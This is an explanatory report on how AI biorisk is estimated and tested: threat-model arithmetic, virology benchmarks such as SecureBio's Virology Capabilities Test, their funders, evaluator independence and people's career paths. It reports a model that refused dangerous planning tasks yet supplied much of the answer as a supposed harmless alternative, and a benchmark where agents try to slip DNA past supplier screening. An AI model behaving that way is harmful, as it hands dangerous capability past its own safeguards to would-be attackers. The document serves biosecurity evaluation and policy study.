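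In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put it at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures show only an order of magnitude.

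Even the order of magnitude of Ord's estimate is hard to defend. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in a 2023 instalment of *Exaggerating the risks* that Ord gives too little support for his estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had calculated much lower risks. Their highest figure, for extinction through bioterrorism, was 1.4 in a million per year, or about 1 in 7,000 per century, and Ord's is about 240 times that. The only number in their paper close to Ord's comes from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, where the median guess for extinction by an engineered pandemic before 2100 was 2 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought their calculated figures were too low because extrapolating from the past left out what they considered the main danger, technology that puts advanced weapons within many more people's reach. Ord's estimate allows for that danger,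 but he relied on judgement to do so, and Thorstad thinks that even the lower figures have little credible support.

Kevin Esvelt (2021), a biologist at MIT, told a congressional subcommittee that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to a credible pandemic-class weapon, but that thousands of people were likely to acquire one in the near future. He was warning about research that tries to predict which viruses could cause pandemics, not about chatbots. His concern was that an attacker could learn what to look for from successful predictions. A year later, in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) wrote that within a decade tens of thousands of "skilled individuals" would be able to obtain the information they needed to start new pandemics single-handedly.

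Retellings sometimes dropped the word "skilled". 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist careers organisation, introduced an interview with Esvelt by warning that new biotechnology was making it easier for "untrained people" to engineer such viruses. The difference matters for AI because an untrained person would depend on a chatbot much more than a skilled person would.

Jonas Sandbrink applied the argument to AI. Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research* introduces him as a doctoral student at the Future of Humanity Institute with fellowships at the Center for Health Security and the Council on Strategic Risks, both of which Open Philanthropy funded. In a 2023 paper, Sandbrink argued that language models could bring known dangers within reach of more people, while *biological design tools*, which predict or design proteins and other biological molecules,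 could help experts make something worse than anything that exists. Ord made much the same point about language models in *The Precipice Revisited*. He argued that very few people want to cause a catastrophe, but the chance that someone will rises with the number of people who could, and language models make that number grow faster.

### Why rare catastrophes dominate the sum

All of these arguments rely on the same calculation. The expected harm in a year is the number of people able to attempt an attack, times the chance that each tries, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the deaths if it does. This table uses invented, round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

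| Invented example | People able to try | Chance that each tries in a year | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Engineered pandemic | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemic, if practical skill stops almost everyone | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 0.1 |

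In the second row, someone attempts a pandemic once a century and succeeds once in a thousand years, yet the expected deaths are 2,000 times those from small attacks that happen every year. A funder who accepts these numbers should spend almost everything on the pandemic threat. The third row lowers only the chance of success, and the conclusion reverses. The two dangers are equal when 1 in 20,000 attempts succeeds. The case for putting engineered pandemics first therefore depends heavily on how much practical skill matters. Experience can't settle that question, because fifty years without a pandemic attack is what one would expect under either row's assumptions.

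Millett and Snyder-Beattie support the same conclusion with data on past terrorism. By the estimate they use, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely, so each tenfold increase in size adds more expected deaths than the one before. Warfare follows the same pattern, with a few large wars accounting for most of the deaths. But to estimate the risk of extinction, they have to extend the pattern from attacks with around a thousand casualties to one with five billion deaths, and there are no observations in between.

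*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) replaced invented numbers with estimates. Luca Righetti, of the policy institute GovAI, considered only epidemics started by an individual or a very small group with an engineered virus. He put the chance of one at 0.15 percent a year without advanced AI help. He estimated that it would rise to about 1 percent if AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, and nobody added safeguards. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the difference at about $100 billion, which is also the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety policy.

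Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were similar. But Righetti's 90 percent range for the higher death figure is wide, from 1,200 to 305,000. The model is better for identifying which assumptions people disagree about than for estimating the size of the danger.

### Turning the story into a test

Testers first have to decide whose abilities to measure, and Righetti's estimates support choosing novices because there are far more of them. Righetti counts about 150,000 biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, and about 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If AI help doubles the share of the biologists who could make a virus, from 20 to 40 percent, that adds 30,000 people. If the same help raises the share of the graduates from 1 to 11 percent, it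 adds two million. Righetti assumes that a biologist is several times likelier to try, but this offsets only a small part of the difference. Novices are also easier to recruit for a study, and a model's help should be easier to detect in people who started with little knowledge.

Next, testers split a weapon project into stages, such as planning, obtaining materials, production and release. They can then test each stage on paper or with harmless substitutes, so nobody has to attempt the whole project. If a novice has an even chance at each of five stages (invented numbers again), the chance of completing all five is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, because the chances multiply. A model that made one stage certain would only double that. Raising every stage to 80 percent would bring the total to 33 percent. A high score on one stage is therefore weak evidence of danger, and tests that omit a stage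 may miss the one that still stops people.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most tests cover design and production. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told the magazine that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. That side clearly affects how many people an attack kills. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical weapon, but released it so badly on the Tokyo subway in 1995 that it killed 14 people instead of hundreds or thousands.

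The early test questions covered textbook knowledge, and by 2023 the leading models were getting nearly all of them right. This was not very alarming, because novices had never failed for lack of textbooks. Testers then turned to laboratory troubleshooting, in which the model reads about a failed experiment and has to work out what went wrong. Experienced researchers answer such questions from memory of past failures, much of which manuals leave out, so the questions are about as close as a written test can get to tacit knowledge. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took SecureBio's troubleshooting test.

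This design barely covers expert teams, although most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A model could save a trained team a year of work and still be useless to a beginner, and a trial with novices would not detect that. The design also omits state programmes, which Righetti says need a separate analysis that his report does not attempt.

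Biological design tools are the other large gap. Most are open source and have no guardrails, so a developer's tests of its own chatbot don't address them. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that the tools with more potential for misuse were no less available than the others. Testers once had a fair reason to treat chatbots separately, because a novice could hardly use a design tool or understand its output. That reason is getting weaker. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects AI agents to run a set of these tools for their users and explain the results in ordinary language. OpenAI's exploratory tests of computational biology in 2026 partly address this.

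### Can practical skill be written down?

The most serious challenge to the threat model predates chatbots and came from two scholars of past weapons programmes. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argued that analysts pay too much attention to information and materials and too little to know-how. Much of this know-how is tacit. People learn it by working beside someone who can already do the task, and it can be lost when a team breaks up. Published protocols leave a good deal out, and competent scientists often fail to repeat each other's work from them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even states with large budgets struggled to develop bioweapons, partly because secrecy and bad management kept their scientists from learning from one another.

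On this view, a small group has almost no chance of success, as in the third row of the table. A chatbot would change little because it supplies text, which attackers have never lacked.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, reply that weapons development doesn't require tacit knowledge in this sense, and that safety assessments that assume it does are too reassuring. They cite people without formal training who completed difficult technical projects, including the Norwegian ultranationalist who made his own explosives for an attack in 2011. They also review attempts to document how scientists construct pathogens, and conclude that text can convey such tasks. From these cases they list "elements of success", the things a person must get right in a technical project, and argue that a language model can describe them in words. They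 also questioned three models from 2024 about one virus and judged the guidance accurate. In the edition RAND published in December 2025, they conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn a dangerous craft alone, but it is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and it comes from chemistry, which doesn't require keeping organisms alive. Aum Shinrikyo is a reasonable counterexample, since the cult attempted several large-scale biological attacks and all of them failed. The exchanges with the models show that the instructions were good, but no novice tried to follow them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel's evidence is also limited, because it comes from a time when someone stuck on a failed experiment could not get patient, expert help at any hour.

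Götting's explanation of the o3 result suggests that each side is right about a different kind of skill. He thinks people call some knowledge tacit because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A language model can, so knowing why an experiment failed may be easier to put into words than it seemed. That explanation doesn't cover handling tiny volumes of liquid without contaminating them, or keeping a team together for a year. If it is right, troubleshooting scores show only that one part of the barrier has weakened. Measuring the rest would require a trial in which novices do real laboratory work.

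Specialists disagreed widely even before they had to consider AI. In 2015 Crystal Boddie, of the Center for Health Security, and colleagues surveyed experts on biological weapons and found no consensus on how likely an attack was. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. A developer who picks a few experts to advise on a threat model may therefore be picking its conclusions too, though the disagreement is no reason to think the risk is small. Righetti seems to have taken some care over whom he consulted, since he thanks Ben Ouagrham-Gormley as well as Brent, Esvelt and Sandbrink in his acknowledgements.

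### What experts withhold

An *information hazard* is true information whose spread could help someone do harm. Biosecurity specialists often withhold such information. In testimony to Congress, Esvelt extended this principle to research, arguing that scientists should avoid compiling a list of pandemic-capable viruses if it would be useful to attackers. Similarly, testers of AI models may publish a score but withhold the questions, the answers, and the steps at which the model helped most.

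Withholding details is usually sensible, but it makes the threat model hard to check from outside. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard will persuade few colleagues to stop publishing unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. A biosecurity expert who believes that a small group could succeed is in the same position, because the most convincing evidence would be a detailed account of how, which the expert should not publish. An outsider who is told only that a way exists cannot tell whether the expert is right, mistaken or repeating what a colleague said.

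Publishing the sceptics' evidence can also be hazardous, because an attacker can learn what to work on from a paper that shows exactly which step most people fail at. Secrecy therefore doesn't always favour the side raising the alarm, but it does favour people with access, who can discuss the evidence in private while everyone else has to decide whom to trust. Because the field is small, several experts who agree may have formed their views in the same conversations.

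Developers also lack some of the relevant information, since governments hold much of the intelligence about who might attempt an attack. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Transformer quotes, that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors" and of how a model's abilities translate into real risk, partly because of restrictions on access to information. Some of the reasoning can be made public without helping an attacker. Righetti put his model online as a calculator, so a reader who thinks that a lack of practical skill stops nearly everyone can lower the model's estimate of how many people have it and see how the total changes. But the reader can't look up the evidence that would show which estimate is right.

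## Who builds the biological tests of AI models, and who pays for them?

AI developers build most of their own safety tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to whoever ran them and finds that 68 percent were internal. Many of the other 166 or so came from the same few outside organisations. The figures cover every subject, and biology may well depend on outsiders more than most, because few AI companies employ people who have spent years growing viruses. Some of the outside suppliers relied on government contracts long before chatbots existed, while others owe much of their growth to Open Philanthropy, so the network can claim only part of the credit for these tests.

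### Contractors, nonprofits and state laboratories

Gryphon Scientific, Rocco Casagrande's company, had been in the business longest. It had advised American officials on biosafety, biosecurity and emergency planning for almost twenty years when AI developers began to want its help. It wrote a set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which OpenAI used to test its models. On 29 April 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and would take on its scientists and planners. The price was not disclosed (Edwards, 2024).

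Deloitte has continued the AI work. *SecureBio*, an unofficial online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, names Deloitte, SecureBio and another contractor, Signature Science, as joint developers of a set of long virology tasks in which an AI agent has to plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Gryphon developed most of its expertise through federal contracts, so effective-altruist money probably contributed little to this part of the supply of tests.

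SecureBio is much closer to the network. Esvelt helped to found it, and Open Philanthropy has given it several grants. One division builds AI tests, and the other, Detection, looks for new outbreaks by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the AI team tripled its staff in 2025. New funding that year included a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving and several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Developers also paid to license the tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave SecureBio a research contract, and SecureBio took part in another for the European Union's AI Office. The team now works on safeguards too, and has supplied lists of dangerous topics that developers used to filter training data.

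SecureBio's four question sets range from routine laboratory methods to things that only a handful of people know. The expert figures for three of the sets come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection AI develops downloadable models and ran SecureBio's tests itself. The GPT-5.5 scores come from SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of the model.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Score that matches or beats the typical expert | GPT-5.5 |
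|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 22.1% | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 200 | 33% | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of special concern | 100 | 31% | 64.7% |
| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge, free-form answers | 96 | 14% | 53.2% |

SecureBio also tests what models can do with software. In ABC-Bench, an AI agent designs DNA fragments that would join into a longer sequence, tries to get fragments past the screening that DNA suppliers use, and writes code for a laboratory robot. In ABLE, an agent works through nine tasks in redesigning a protein. BioTIER measures refusals, with 398 prompts that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer.

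FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, made LAB-Bench to measure how useful models are to biologists. Developers also adopted it as a test of danger, since a model that can plan a harmless cloning experiment can probably plan a harmful one. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces a harder version, on which the leading models scored 26 to 46 points lower than on the matching parts of the original, mostly because they had to write their own answers and find the files they needed. Tests of this kind measure skills that could help either a drug company or an attacker, and their makers didn't design them to distinguish between the two uses.

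RAND tested whether seven AI agents could choose a suitable biological design tool for a given task, then studied how they used two of these tools, EVEscape and ESM3. Coefficient Giving lists RAND as a grantee for research on AI hardware and the theft of models, but this is not evidence that it paid for the test.

National laboratories play a smaller visible part. Leodex's *OpenAI launches biodefense program with $30M Valthos investment* mentions that OpenAI is working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on the safety of AI in bioscience. State testing institutes both run evaluations and commission them, as in CAISI's contract with SecureBio. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four possible arrangements: a government builds the test, a government hires a contractor, a third party builds it with a grant, or the AI company builds it alone. In biology these overlap a great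 deal. SecureBio receives government contracts, philanthropic grants and payments from developers at the same time, so a government that commissions a test from it is partly using expertise that Open Philanthropy paid to build.

### How SecureBio made the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is this small industry's best-known test. Chow reported in *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic* that SecureBio made it with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Open Philanthropy's general support for SecureBio probably covered part of the cost. The only grant that mentions the test by name paid for a later addition to it.

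SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team built its test. They wanted questions about practical problems that a virologist would take to a colleague, with answers that nobody could simply look up. They recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where the project was easier to explain than by email. Every contributor had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years.

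Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. The team then removed any question that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322, of which 221 included an image, such as a picture of cells that had grown badly. The team had excluded general molecular biology from the start, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous to put in a test.

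The team then gave virologists sets of questions matched to the areas in which they considered themselves strongest, to get a human score for comparison. The virologists averaged only 22.1 percent, partly because the scoring is strict. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

Suppose a question scored by that rule has seven statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The virologist would get all seven right about 21 percent of the time. Someone who judges each statement correctly 91 percent of the time would get all seven right about 52 percent of the time. On these invented figures, the gap between the average expert and GPT-5.5 is 11 percentage points per statement. That is still a real advantage, but "22 percent against 52"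 makes specialists sound much more ignorant than they are. All-or-nothing scoring may still be fair for a long procedure where one bad judgement can ruin the experiment.

Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, so the test measures how well someone can reproduce the consensus of a small group. SecureBio thinks this favors models, because they have been trained on the views of hundreds of specialists. It also found a few cases in which models consistently gave a different answer from the key, and in those cases the key may have been wrong.

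In March 2025 Open Philanthropy made a $37,000 grant, *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, to measure how well experts do on VCT when they work together. A group is the better comparison because a virologist whose experiment fails asks colleagues for help. If groups of experts score far above 22 percent, a model's lead over individuals would mainly mean that it can replace help from colleagues. That would matter a good deal to a novice working alone, but much less to a trained team.

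### What the scores did to decisions

In the published results, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 43.8 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 percent and an older Claude model 33.6 percent. The earliest model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the test was available to show it. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had outscored every expert who had taken VCT, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had done earlier.

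A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Experts average 21.1 percent on the 107 questions that need no image. Reflection AI ran 13 models on these questions, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, scored highest at 56.4 percent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards can't keep this ability from people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

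Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model cards or risk frameworks, according to Mueller and Donoughe. VCT also came up throughout a congressional hearing on AI and biology. Its role in the decisions to tighten safeguards is less clear. A VCT score can't show by itself that a model has crossed a threshold such as OpenAI's High, because the test covers methods that virologists use every day for legitimate work and doesn't include hands-on lab work.

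VCT probably mattered mainly because it made it very hard for developers to argue, as they once could, that their models lacked the practical knowledge of a trained virologist. Anthropic took its precautionary step with Claude Opus 4 within weeks of the VCT results, but it had other tests as well, and the timing alone doesn't show how much weight this one carried.

The scores also affected forecasts. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a survey in which experts and experienced forecasters estimated that an AI system matching top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Within months, models had reached some of those capabilities. The forecast therefore used a written test score as a measure of danger before anyone had established how well such scores predict what people can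 do in a laboratory. Mueller and Donoughe say the link between benchmark results and real-world risk remains an open question, and they made it a focus of SecureBio's work for 2026.

The tests are becoming too easy to distinguish one model from another. All 13 models that Reflection AI examined beat the expert reference on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with scores from 48.3 to 61 percent. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored highest. The company published the result and released Beam, even though it had scored twice as high as the typical expert on questions about the pathogens that most worry biosecurity specialists. Either Reflection judged the test a poor guide to danger or it thought that one more capable model would make little difference. Neither view is unreasonable, but a developer could make either argument about almost any score.

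### The grants to SecureBio, and what the funder wants next

Open Philanthropy's grants to SecureBio include the following, from its own grant pages.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| General support, three years | $4,000,000 |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory, for detecting outbreaks | $3,430,000 |
| Research on risks from advanced biotechnology, three years | $1,420,937 |
| Early-warning project led by Jeff Kaufman | $340,000 |
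| Virology Capabilities Test with groups of experts | $37,000 |
| Public dashboard of AI scores | $18,550 |

These grants total about $9.2 million, of which only $55,550, or 0.6 percent, is explicitly for AI tests. That figure understates the funder's role, because general support can also pay the salaries of people who write questions, recruit virologists and negotiate access to unreleased models. About $5.4 million of the total is general support or broad research money, and the grant pages don't show how much of it went to AI. Nor do Mueller and Donoughe give the size of the multi-year grant they secured in 2025. On the published figures, the funder could have paid for very little of SecureBio's AI work or for most of it. But SecureBio tripled the size of a team after winning the multi-year grant, so it presumably spent some of that money on the new staff.

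Open Philanthropy made the $1.4 million grant under its biosecurity programme and the VCT grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The small grants also brought a lot of visibility. Its $18,550 grant supported a dashboard on which SecureBio now shows more than a dozen measures for models from nine companies over more than three years, including a single index of biological capability.

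Coefficient Giving lists biological and cyber benchmarks "adopted by national AI safety institutes" among the successes of its funding. Its examples are LAB-Bench, for biology, and Cybench, a set of hacking tasks from Stanford. The claim is plausible, though Coefficient Giving names no institute in the article and says only that both benchmarks are used in testing before release. A funder set on making biology the main worry would have had little reason to also pay for Cybench, the standard test in a rival domain.

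In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy argued that AI capability evaluations in general were not on track to play the role people expected of them, and offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $5 million. In its 2026 biosecurity call, Coefficient Giving sought evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger" and safeguards that can withstand a determined attacker.

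One suggestion in the call was a "rule-in" evaluation of whether models can help experts with new and dangerous pathogens. VCT has mostly been used to rule danger out. A low score gives the developer some reassurance, but every leading model now does well, so developers can learn little more from this kind of test. A rule-in test would have to resemble the real task closely enough that a pass would itself be alarming. Such a test is expensive, and the best one is also the most likely to generate dangerous knowledge.

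The call also included questions about how fast downloadable models are catching up on weapons-related skills and whether certain biological datasets are a real bottleneck. Its premise is that AI-assisted weapons are a serious danger, so it is hardly neutral. But it is not simply a request for more frightening test scores, because the answers to these questions could be reassuring.

### Money from outside the network

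AI developers are the most obvious outside source of funding for these tests. They employ staff and pay for contracts and licences. They also pool money through the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who share over $5 million.

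Four of the 11 projects in this round concern biology, and three others concern cybersecurity. SecureBio received money to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. FutureHouse received money to build benchmarks for experimental design. Faculty, a British AI company, is automating the search for biosecurity weaknesses in models, and the California Institute of Technology is building a detector for dangerous proteins that imitate known ones.

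The fund, too, is linked to the network through one of its philanthropic donors, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its other donors, including the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, have much broader interests. Companies that need a biology test quickly will naturally go to organisations that already have one, so industry money sometimes reached groups that the network had helped to establish. SecureBio and FutureHouse, for example, had both received support from Open Philanthropy.

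OpenAI gave a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), another former Open Philanthropy grantee. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research* reports that OpenAI committed $1 million in total to 14 organisations. An even split would give each about $71,000, but NTI's actual share is unknown. Each recipient could also get up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. NTI is using its grant to work out how companies and biosecurity experts in different countries can share information about AI-related threats without breaking local rules. This work won't produce a new test, but it may help with the secrecy that makes the threat model hard to check.

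The Hewlett Foundation's grant addresses the central problem much more directly. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a project funded in September 2026. Researchers led by Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia plan to recruit about 150 advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students in biology and related fields, and randomly assign them to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols with either a leading AI model or a web search alone. Signature Science will score the protocols and try to carry them out in a laboratory with harmless organisms, without knowing which group wrote each one.

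The study would show whether a model with a high benchmark score helps people write protocols that work. It wouldn't show whether the students could do the laboratory work themselves, because professionals will do it. Even so, it should be a better guide than another question set. The funder is a large general-purpose foundation with no obvious stake in the result. The $3.4 million grant is about 90 times what Open Philanthropy paid for the group baseline on VCT, though the Virginia team will also study whether one can remove risky knowledge from a model without making it worse for ordinary use.

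The largest sums come from the British government and the AI companies, but they are not mainly for tests. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, announced £100 million of public money for a new independent nonprofit. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab will first try to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

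Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share comes as credits rather than cash. A credit is worth its full price only to someone who would otherwise have bought it, and it costs the company less than that to provide. The government had not named a director, a site or a start date, or said how many years the £100 million must last. The £120 million that Stan reports for the AI Security Institute, part of the same package, may matter more for testing.

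### How much of the testing money comes from the network?

Nobody can calculate a reliable percentage from the published figures. That would require knowing developers' spending on their own biologists, the licence fees they pay SecureBio, the value of the government contracts, and the share of each general grant that goes to AI. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* comes closest to an overall account. It finds that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funds the outside evaluations, and that this concentration is greater than chance would produce. But it counts evaluations in system cards rather than dollars, and it can trace only disclosed funding.

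Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, make up "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and says that other donors could correct its blind spots. It knows the grants better than anyone, but its statement covers all AI safety philanthropy, not just biology tests, and leaves out spending by companies and governments. Because developers do so much testing in-house, a funder could supply most of the philanthropic money and still provide a small part of what the world spends on biology tests.

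It seems fairly safe to say that the network's money was important to SecureBio and helped pay for LAB-Bench, and that SecureBio's tests and LAB-Bench became common reference points. But the network did not finance biological testing as a whole, given Gryphon's history, Deloitte's involvement and developers' internal work.

Share of spending may also be a poor measure of influence here. Once a good question set exists, running it on the next model costs very little, and each developer that adopts it gives the others more reason to use it, because they want comparable scores. VCT defined "practical virology knowledge" in the documents of five competing companies without needing anything close to five companies' budgets.

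### Evaluators who take money from the companies they test

A different conflict of interest arises when a developer pays for the assessment of its own model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies whose products they assess, which puts their objectivity at risk, and proposes a pooled industry fund. The AI Safety Fund already somewhat resembles one, but the Frontier Model Forum has managed it directly since the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, began to wind down in 2025. The Forum's founding members are four of the companies that an assessor might need to criticise.

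The effective-altruist money that critics complain about can also ease this worry, because a tester with a long philanthropic grant can risk losing a developer's business. Plenty of business from developers likewise lets a tester ignore a foundation's preferences. Developers usually want to hear that their models are safe, while a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risk may be more receptive to evidence of danger. Having both kinds of funder may therefore be healthier than having only one, though a tester could also end up trying not to annoy either.

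SecureBio has published rules for its assessments. It asks some companies to cover its costs, refuses money from others, and discloses which it did in each case. It accepts no payment that depends on the results, and it keeps control of the methods and the write-up. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have unfavourable findings removed. SecureBio keeps some tasks private so that companies can't train on them, and it checks whether models do worse on these than on the tasks it has shared. The rules build on an AI Evaluator Forum standard that SecureBio, as a member, helped to write, so evaluators are largely setting the rules for their own independence.

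The rules faced a hard test in April 2026, when OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for assessing GPT-5.5 while SecureBio's Detection division was hoping for a large grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The foundation later granted it $17.2 million. SecureBio says that the money can pay only for Detection, and that the AI team has separate leadership and budgets.

The AI team published a critical assessment of GPT-5.5 while the grant was still undecided. With OpenAI's outer filters off, the model often refused a dangerous task but then supplied much of the answer as a supposedly harmless alternative. In one planning task it refused in every run, yet many of its "alternative" plans met the criteria for the original task. An evaluator trying to protect a grant seems unlikely to have published this. SecureBio later reported missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra and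 OpenAI changed the model, which also counts in the arrangement's favour.

Despite two good episodes, testers might still gradually come to give a familiar client the benefit of the doubt without anyone asking them to. Funding them several years in advance would reduce that temptation more than paying a fee for each model, because they would not be wondering about the next job while writing up the last one. But developers would still control access to their models. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April, and spent about 22 hours of expert time in open-ended conversation with it. OpenAI set those dates, and could have done so whoever was paying for the tests.

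## How did people move between biosecurity, AI safety, developers and governments?

Jason Matheny started out in public health, spent years in American intelligence, founded a think tank with Open Philanthropy's money, worked in the White House and now runs RAND. For a few months in 2023 he was also a trustee of Anthropic. Hardly anyone else has worked in so many parts of the network, but several people have followed part of the same route. Critics in Washington came to see that route as a way for donors with a stake in AI companies to shape AI policy. Public records cover the jobs and the money fairly well, but contain much less about whether any of these people led a government or a developer to test models for biological dangers.

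### Training routes and who paid for them

Some people also entered the field through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Andrew Snyder-Beattie left it to run Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants. Cassidy Nelson, a doctor who worked on pandemic policy at the institute, went on to lead biosecurity work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the institute, which Oxford closed in 2024, and also funds the Centre.

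The Council on Strategic Risks, a security institute in Washington, runs biosecurity fellowships, and Jonas Sandbrink held one of them. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) lists grants of $326,500 and $141,222 for the fellowships alone, and a later grant of $6.53 million that also covers policy work and general costs. It also funded a policy fellowship at the University of Maryland and a biosecurity coworking space, gave $7,500 for a biosecurity networking event run by Effective Altruism UK, and gave individuals grants to retrain or change careers.

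The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, is the most direct route into government. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded, and Matheny sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time.

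The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows Horizon to pay its fellows while they work for the government. Others had used similar arrangements before. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science also pays for fellows in Congress.

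### Eight careers

| Person | Path |
|---|---|
| Jaime Yassif | US Defense Department, then Open Philanthropy, then the Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Future of Humanity Institute, then Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) |
| Cassidy Nelson | Future of Humanity Institute, then the Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Jason Matheny | Oxford, then US intelligence research, CSET, the White House and RAND |
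| Jeff Alstott | US intelligence research, then the White House, then RAND |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET, then the White House |
| Jade Leung | AI governance research at Oxford, then OpenAI, then the UK AI Security Institute |
| Holden Karnofsky | GiveWell, then Open Philanthropy, then Anthropic |

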